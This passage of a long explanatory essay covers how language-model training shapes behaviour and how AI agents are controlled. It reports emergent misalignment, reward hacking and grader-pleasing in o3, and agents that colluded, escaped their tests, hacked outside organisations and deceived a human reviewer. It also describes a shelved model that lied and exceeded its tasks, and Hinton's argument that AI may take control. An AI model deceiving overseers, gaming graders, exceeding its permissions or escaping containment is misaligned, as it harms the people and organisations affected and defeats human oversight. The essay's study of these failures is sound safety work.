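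The starting model does not determine everything, though. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a small chatbot chose its own reward for each answer, with no criteria. Sixty training runs from the same model produced quite different characters, including one that loved the universe and one that praised its own answers as "a full Band 10/10". Real developers specify much more than this, but chance can help determine whatever a reward leaves open.

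### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on a narrow task changed its behaviour far beyond that task. They first reported this in February 2025.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. On new coding requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also answered harmless questions by asserting that AIs should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice, an effect they named emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.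 The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, but weaker models hardly showed the effect.

They compared these models with three controls:

- models that they trained in a very similar way, but on secure code
- models that they trained to comply with harmful requests
- models that they trained on the same insecure code, but with users who had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.

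None of the controls became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because the code was identical and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the replies matters more than their content. A programmer who hides a security hole from a customer is malicious, unlike one who writes it on request for a security class.

The second control distinguishes this effect from the loss of refusals described earlier. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

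The effect also occurred without code. Another training set consisted of 14,927 number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and it often featured numbers such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on these sequences too, most clearly when the questions had the same format as the training data. By mid-2025, other researchers had produced the effect at rates of up to 40% with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It also appeared in pretrained models that had never had safety training, so a quirk of post-training cannot be the whole cause.

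The percentages come from a few questions chosen to bring out the effect. GPT-4o itself judged the answers, and most of the training sets were at least partly artificial. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. The difference from the controls is harder to dismiss, since the same judge scored the controls' answers too.

### How shared representations could spread a bad habit

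The interference formula that explained how one lesson damages another can also explain how a bad habit spreads. Suppose an output unit sets how harmful a reply is, from 0 to 1. Two hidden units feed it through weights that start at 0. The first represents the assistant's general character and has an activity of 2 in every conversation. The second has an activity of 1, but only when the user wants code.

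We now train the network to output 1 for coding requests. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights settle at 0.4 and 0.2, which give 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. A medical question activates only the first unit, which represents character, so the network now outputs 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and most of what it learned from coding requests carries over.

If the general unit has an activity of 0.5, the same training raises the medical output to just 0.2. That would fit the weaker models if they have a less developed representation of what kind of assistant is speaking. The example can also explain the teaching control. The original model would probably have written insecure code for a user who asked for it. If its output for such requests was already 0.9, training had only 0.1 to correct, and the medical output would rise by 0.08.

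Studies of models' internals support this kind of explanation. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find features that training on insecure code had strengthened, one of which represented a "toxic persona". Other groups found directions in a model's activity that raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers when researchers add or subtract them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activity before and after narrow training. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions. A model's activity on a question before the training could also help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the effects of narrow training on activity are visible even in the first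 few tokens of random text.

This leaves open why training doesn't produce a model that writes bad code but is otherwise pleasant. One proposed answer is that gradient descent finds the general solution, broad misalignment, more easily than the narrow one. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), Intelligibberish's second-hand summary of the research, reports that the general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to disturbance.

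The theory of the 1980s predicted that a lesson about one item would spread to others that share its units, as with the apes and onions. But it gave no way to know that insecure code and praise for Nazis share units in a language model. The two might have had little overlap, so the theory was equally compatible with a model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved well. The intent-based account of emergent misalignment came after the result, which Betley and colleagues say surprised even researchers in the field. According to Intelligibberish, AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments also failed to predict it.

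### Undoing the damage

The remedies researchers have found take fairly little effort. OpenAI's researchers mixed insecure and secure code and found that misalignment emerged only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Further training on a small number of good examples also reduced it markedly, even when those examples came from an unrelated field. Other researchers suppressed the misaligned direction during training. Betley and colleagues did not find stopping training early promising, because the model was still getting better at the coding task while its misalignment grew.

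A developer can use these remedies only after noticing the problem, and RL can create it without anyone preparing a bad data set. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat in real coding environments also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts that three measures helped: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, which is called "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting works on the same principle as the teaching control, because a model with permission to cheat is not defying anyone. Anthropic's result also seems to depend on the set-up. Its model had first been trained on documents about such cheating, whereas the later work used RL alone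 and found cheating without severe misalignment.

Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI by rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the fields they had trained on, and the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. If a few thousand bad examples can shift a model's general character, developers have some reason to hope that good examples can too.

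### Models that try to please the grader

A model can earn high rewards by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader, the process that scores its replies, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two strategies produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as a model's tendency to adapt its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, with the ordinary next-token loss, on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbook pages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code while users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents described only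 the preferences and never showed an AI acting on them. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users' preferences.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one RL run without safety training. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not become more responsive to authorities in general.

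A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the late version had already broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read the documents. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished therefore did not make it less honest, but learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word. This is useful to developers who can see what the grader rewards, but it is worrying in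 situations where the model believes that nobody is grading.

The researchers checked the method on models with known habits. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points more than the alternative. The gap was 86 points in a version that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points in another model, Kimi K2.5. The method was less successful with a model that the researchers had trained to please users, because that model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

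The evidence that reward-seeking rises during RL comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a result of zero on a new model might only mean that the documents were unsuitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the rise in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. RL may increase reward-seeking in some training runs and not in others, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo.

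### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to replace such arguments about motives with measurement. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers checked the framework in several RL pipelines.

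One such pressure may come from varied training. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggested that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety could make it dominant even if it was very rare at the start. Suppose a model has 1,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in 100 attempts. With 100 kinds of task, that falls to ten. The strategy of asking "What will the grader check?" can be rewarded in all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

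This is a problem for developers because they usually rely on varied training to prevent narrow habits. Varied training worked for ALVINN, which could not have learned to please its grader because nothing in its camera images represented one. A pretrained language model was trained on text about graders, tests and AI training, so the idea of pleasing a grader is available to it before RL begins.

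Seeking reward is only one of the motives that varied training could favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motives and says it is far from certain that any will arise. Trait Selection Decomposition could help test whether a model has them, but only for traits that somebody has already thought of and can recognise in the model's behaviour.

### What pretraining gives developers

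The same reading also taught the model what people consider fair, rude or criminal. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming that people would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. Hinton pointed out in a 2018 lecture that language systems have a lot of linguistic knowledge, but that "it wasn't put in by people". Developers did not have to define words or write down common sense about how to treat people.

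Pretraining on text makes it possible to control a model with plain language. Turing expected that a teacher could convey very little through rewards and punishments alone, but a pretrained model can also be given instructions in words. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could tell such a model to make as many bottles as the shop can sell, and its reply would probably include a question about breakages. Developers can also write down principles and use a model to check replies against them, as Anthropic has done since 2022.

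Plain language can even change what a model learns from an example. In a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, a short explanation in the request that the insecure code was for teaching kept the same code from making the model broadly misaligned. This wasn't possible with the networks of the 1980s. The family-tree network, for example, had no input through which its makers could explain why an answer was right.

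Soares objects, however, that a model can learn what people want without caring about it. The late version of o3 had read that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in one transcript it recalled this before breaking its promise. The objection fits this case well, although safety training might have changed the outcome.

Developers can also choose the text a model is pretrained on. Højmark and colleagues' invented documents changed behaviour without containing any examples of it, which suggests that ordinary text about AI could do the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about AIs that behave well lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about AIs that misbehave raised it. Later post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

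Leaving text out of pretraining also works for some purposes. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons before pretraining. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than models given safeguards only after pretraining, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. Filtering avoids the weakness of unlearning when a developer can identify the unwanted knowledge in advance, because little of it is in the weights for retraining to bring back. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a model that can search for information needs other safeguards.

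## What changed when networks began to act as agents?

An agent's output is an action, such as a web search, a command or an email, that a program carries out immediately, whereas a chatbot's reply has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it.

### From one answer to a course of conduct

An agent works in a loop. The model reads a task and a description of its tools, then writes a command. A program runs the command and adds the result to what the model has read, and the model uses all of this to choose its next command. An agent repairing a faulty program might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else, perhaps several hundred times.

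Neural networks whose outputs affect their next inputs are older than language models. Each steering decision by ALVINN, a network that drove a vehicle, changed the next camera image it received. But ALVINN could only steer, whereas an agent with a command line can do most of what a person can do with a computer.

The number of possible action sequences also grows very fast with the number of steps. With 20 commands available at each of 50 steps, there are 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences, whereas the digit reader had ten outputs. Checking each action separately is not enough, because actions that are harmless alone can cause harm together. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder, then an hour later make the folder public so that a colleague can open a chart, which would also publish the list.

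### Why an imitator's mistakes can multiply

Pomerleau had noticed that a small steering error could put the van in a position missing from its training data. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how much such errors could worsen the performance of any system that learns by copying an expert.

Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

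learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

With an error rate ε of 0.001 and T = 1,000 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 1,000. If errors did not compound, it would be Tε, or 1.

An extra cost of 1,000 would mean that every step went as badly as possible, so the theorem sets no useful limit for a task this long. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, and explains informally where the square comes from. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). A learner that is then completely lost incurs the maximum cost at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this cost by the chance of a first error at step t, and summing over all t, gives the third column below for ε = 0.001.

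| Steps | Errors do not compound | Lost after the first error | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Making the task ten times longer, from 100 steps to 1,000, multiplies the cost of being lost by about 75.

A learner that can recover from its mistakes does much better. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches by itself. Over T steps, the extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the length of the task. If each mistake adds five steps, a 1,000-step task with an error rate of 0.001 has an extra cost of at most 5 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 5 steps.

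The error rate in this version is harder to achieve, because the learner has to do well in situations that its own mistakes create. Ross and colleagues proposed a training method for this called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on all the examples collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Pomerleau's shifted camera images had served the same purpose in 1991, and reinforcement learning partly serves it for agents today.

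But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, consulting an expert during training does not help at all. Some mistakes are also impossible to recover from. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, u is as large as the rest of the task, however good the agent's training was.

### LeCun's argument about long answers

A language model that writes one token at a time is in a similar position, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. By the formula they give, an error rate of 0.001 in training leads to about 284 mistakes in a sequence of 1,000.

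Yann LeCun, who designed the digit readers, has used a simpler calculation to argue that language models have no future in their present form. In slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

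P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the probability of error per token, e, is 1%, the probability that a 100-token answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a 1,000-token answer, it is about 0.00004. LeCun concluded that such models cannot be made factual or non-toxic, that they are "not controllable", and that the field needs a different design.

The algebra is not disputed, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that the formula holds only if errors are independent and cannot be repaired, and that whether real systems meet these conditions has to be tested by experiment. LeCun stated the independence assumption on the slides, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

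Allowing for repair changes the result completely. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with a probability of 0.01 at each step, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with a probability of 0.2. In the long run, it is on track for

0.2 / (0.01 + 0.2) ≈ 95%

of the time, and a longer task does not lower this figure. LeCun's formula is the special case in which the chance of getting back is zero.

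*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) keeps LeCun's approach but divides tokens into two groups. A model is likely to go wrong at a few key tokens, such as the choice of method in a proof, while the rest are nearly automatic. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest have a 0.001% error rate, the answer has about an 81% chance of being correct.

The division makes no difference for this one answer, since a single average error rate would give the same 0.81. It matters for longer answers, because the paper also claims that key tokens become rarer as length increases. If their number grows only with the square root of the length, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about 63 of them and is correct with a probability of about 0.48, compared with 0.12 under a constant average error rate. The probability of a correct answer still falls with length, but more slowly.

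### What long tasks show about compounding

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the most useful data on how agents perform on long tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time those people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the agent is usually several times faster than the people were.

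In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

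We can convert these figures into an error rate like LeCun's by assuming that each minute of human work carries a fixed chance of a fatal mistake. A horizon of 110 minutes then means an error rate of about 0.63% per minute, and a horizon of 27 hours means about 0.043%. The rate fell about fifteenfold in a year and a half, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. Even if the formula were right, long tasks would not stay out of reach permanently as long as e keeps halving every few months.

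The formula also fits the data badly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a fixed error rate predicts that it should succeed in about 40% to 63% of attempts. METR usually runs each task six times, so GPT-5 should succeed every time on fewer than 7% of these tasks. It actually succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, so its failures depended much more on the task than on chance errors during an attempt.

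Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. This does not fit a fixed error rate per minute, under which a model that succeeds on 95% of the 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, of the 30-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time.

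The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

LeCun's argument is stronger where mistakes are hard to notice. An agent that writes software can run the tests and see that something is wrong, so it has a good chance of recovering. Many other tasks provide no such signal. METR's November update included some of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of them useful,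 and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's extrapolation relies on a second index of model ability, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so the gap could be smaller. Its direction is still what one would expect, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and clearly specified, unlike ordinary work.

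The formula is most useful for control when applied to actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent does something irreversible and forbidden once in 100,000 actions, and a typical task takes 1,000 actions. The chance that a task includes at least one such action is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. A company that runs 10,000 of these tasks a day would have about 100 tasks with a forbidden, irreversible action each day, even if the agents completed all their work.

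### Agents that left their tests

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave a group of agents questions designed to test their hacking skills. Instead of answering them, the agents began to collude on how to cheat, exchanging ideas on a message board they had set up. OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). The agents also spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

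InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but together they pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

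Several kinds of control failed here. Bounding failed because the barriers between the agents, and between the agents and the internet, did not hold. Supervision failed because the people who could have shut the agents down did not know anything was wrong. Training had also produced models that were prone to cheating. Testing a single agent would probably have missed the problem, because the attack depended on the agents working together.

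In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had left a test and hacked three organisations, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes more cases, disclosed on 4 August. OpenAI reported two further incidents, including one in which a model broke into a real website. The UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented identities to pressure one of the people who approve changes, and when a bystander raised the alarm, it denied that the code was malicious. The institute had not previously seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world.

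This last case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on human approval, because the agent tried to get around the human check by deceiving the person responsible for it. The clerk who checked doubtful cheques had to deal with bad handwriting, but the cheque-reading system could not try to persuade the clerk.

All these agents were being tested, and at least some of the tests involved hacking, so the incidents do not show how often an agent doing office work would behave like this. Constantin also describes the effects as limited. But the agents made steady progress by means their developers had not allowed, which does not look like the compounding errors in Ross and Bagnell's theorem, where an imitator's mistake leads to more mistakes. Making agents less error-prone could make this problem worse.

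### A shelved model and the regulators' response

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August and promised to strengthen its training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought these were good practical steps but criticised the company for saying little about its decisions and safety culture.

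A month later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help.

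Training had failed to give this model the character its developers wanted, but testing caught the problem, and the company did not release the model to the public. This is encouraging for the oldest form of bounding, which is not to use the machine. But withholding a model from the public does not prevent harm during internal testing, which is when the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

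Regulators have mostly responded with inquiries under existing laws. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The European Commission has asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

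The European inquiry may run into a gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Lawmakers presumably assumed that research on a model would stay inside the laboratory, but these tests reached outside it.

### How agents differ from the early networks in use

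The networks that banks and engineers used in the 1990s were easier to contain for reasons that had little to do with backpropagation.

| | Cheque reader or ALVINN | Agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | An amount of money or a steering direction | Nearly anything a person can do with a computer |
| Fallback | A clerk or driver who could take over | A person who may not see most of the actions |
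| Inputs | Cheques and roads much like those in training | Web pages, messages and the results of its own actions |
| Knowledge of being tested | None | Sometimes recognises a test |

Researchers used to rely on test results to predict how a network would behave in use, but this method is less reliable when the network can recognise a test. LeCun and colleagues could estimate how their reader would perform in a bank from its results on 646 cheques, because the network responded to a cheque in the same way wherever it came from. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

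Such tests could greatly understate how often an agent misbehaves. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Its testers will observe misbehaviour in only 0.2 × 2% = 0.4% of their tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the true rate.

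### Which early safeguards still work

Restricting what a system can do remains the most dependable safeguard, because it doesn't require anyone to understand or trust the model. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries doesn't need a command line. But an agent's limits are usually software that it can interact with, whereas the cheque reader could output only digits. Developers therefore have to test those limits against capable agents that are trying to get past them, both alone and in groups.

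The banks' rule for rejecting doubtful cheques also still makes sense, but it leads to a different policy for agents. If human review costs $5 and a bad action would cost $1 million, the agent should act alone only when the chance of a bad outcome is below 1 in 200,000 ($5 / $1,000,000). No confidence score is reliable enough to identify such a small chance. The practical policy is to require approval for every action of that type, such as deleting a database or publishing code, and to let the agent take easily reversed actions on its own. The reviewer should also have a source of information that the agent does not control, since an agent may misdescribe what it has done.

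Training on recovery is still useful, and it is probably one reason agents do so much better on long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts. It makes agents more reliable at reaching their goal but doesn't restrict how they reach it.

Freezing a network's weights gives less protection against changes in its behaviour when the network acts as an agent. An agent can save notes, read them the next day and exchange messages with other agents, so its behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Developers therefore need to record and limit what agents store and share, which was unnecessary for networks that only read cheques.

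Human supervision needs to change the most. The person beside ALVINN saw the same road as the network and could take the wheel at once. Nobody can read every action of 700 agents as it happens, so developers use other AI models and automatic alarms to choose what people review. These monitors can fail too, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that frontier models are getting harder to monitor. In 1960, Wiener worried about machines too fast for their operators to follow. At OpenAI, the collusion went undiscovered for weeks, long enough that even a slow machine could have done damage.

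## Are the pioneers of neural networks good guides to controlling today's models?

The agent incidents of 2026 gave new urgency to an argument among the people who built the early networks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. LeCun and Bengio had also worked together on the cheque reader. Few people know the early networks better than these four, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is likely to become and what developers should build instead.

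### Hinton's argument from understanding to takeover

Hinton's argument starts with the family-tree network, as he explained in a 2024 talk that Buntz (2024) reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*. With the steps he has added since, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model converts words into features, lets the features interact, and uses the result to predict the next word. The 1985 network did the same on a tiny scale.
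2. This is what understanding language consists of, in people as well as machines.
3. Systems that understand will become more intelligent than people.
4. Whatever goal an intelligent agent has, it will find it useful to stay in operation and gain more control.
5. Less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones.

Hinton concludes that AI may well take control away from people.

Only the first two premises rest on early research, and the second is disputed. Hinton presented the 1985 network as a theory of how people learn what words mean, while linguists such as Noam Chomsky hold that human language depends on innate structures that these models lack. The conclusion hardly depends on who is right, because an agent can find and exploit a security hole whether or not it understands language as people do.

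The fourth premise comes from general reasoning about goals. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, relays an example Hinton gave in September. A moderately intelligent AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world. More intelligence would therefore help with Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose. Hinton does not think it would help people stay in charge, because even a benevolent AI might take over simply to get things done.

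Hinton knows of one exception to the fifth premise, a baby controlling its mother. In August 2025 he therefore proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects that most such AIs would want to keep these instincts because they would not want people to die.

Belrose had used parental feelings as evidence that even crude training rules can reliably produce care for others, so an optimist and a pessimist both rely on this example. But evolution gave mothers their instincts, while developers would have to produce them by training, and the proposal includes no method for doing so. Hinton himself doubts that current training can produce them. In a November 2026 lecture, which Field (2026) describes in *‘Sock puppets’*, he said that a system whose answers people like may not pursue the goals they intended.

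### Hopfield on hidden properties

Hopfield's argument is shorter and draws more on his own research. In the Nobel Prize's interview *John J. Hopfield* (2024), he said that people who do not understand why a system is so powerful do not understand how to control it. CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* reports his reasoning that a large system's behaviour depends on all its interactions together, so its makers cannot be sure that the properties they started with will survive once every interaction is present. He said something unwanted may be "lying hidden in the works". He compared this to ice-nine, a crystal in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that is meant to help soldiers cope with mud but freezes the world's oceans.

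Hopfield's 1982 network sometimes settled into meaningless states even though he had calculated every weight, which supports the premise that neural networks can have hidden properties. Emergent misalignment is a modern example of an unwanted property that surprised even specialists.

The link Hopfield draws between understanding and control is weaker. People rode horses for thousands of years without knowing how a horse's brain works, and meteorologists understand hurricanes fairly well but cannot steer them. But riders had long experience of how horses behave, including when they bolt. Developers release new models every few months, so nobody has time to gain comparable experience of any one of them. Hopfield also said he was unnerved because he did not know the limits within which people could safely use the technology, and the comparison with horses does not address that concern.

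Hopfield does not ask for an explanation of every weight. In the interview, he compared understanding a network to studying storms, which scientists can do without following each nitrogen molecule. He had a theory of this kind for his own network, based on its energy. Nobody has found a similar quantity for predicting how a language model will behave.

### LeCun's alternative to fine-tuning

LeCun agrees that today's language models are unreliable, but he is much less worried about machines that are more intelligent than people. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview by Google's James Manyika, LeCun argues that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but people can ask infinitely many, so many rare prompts will always fall outside the training set and the model may answer them with nonsense. In a February 2025 talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that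 AI systems should be controllable and safe by design, not through fine-tuning. His calculation about compounding errors was a separate argument for a similar conclusion.

Early research supports LeCun's premise about missing examples, since ALVINN steered badly on bends that its training roads did not include. The premise is only partly true of pretrained models, because Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code showed that training can affect a model's responses to prompts far outside the training set. But developers often cannot predict which behaviour will carry over, so LeCun's conclusion that fine-tuning cannot guarantee safety still holds, though for a somewhat different reason.

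LeCun wants to build systems around a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. The system would search for actions whose predicted result best meets an objective that people have set. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed making some of the system's costs permanent, so that learning could not change them. He has since called such limits guardrails. In the notation we used for Kelley's solar sail, the system would solve this problem:

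choose the actions u(k) to minimise C(x(N)), while keeping G(x(k)) ≤ L at every step k

Here C measures how far the final state is from the objective, G measures how harmful a state is, and L is the most harm allowed. Kelley knew the equations that gave each new state, whereas LeCun's system would have to learn them, largely from video.

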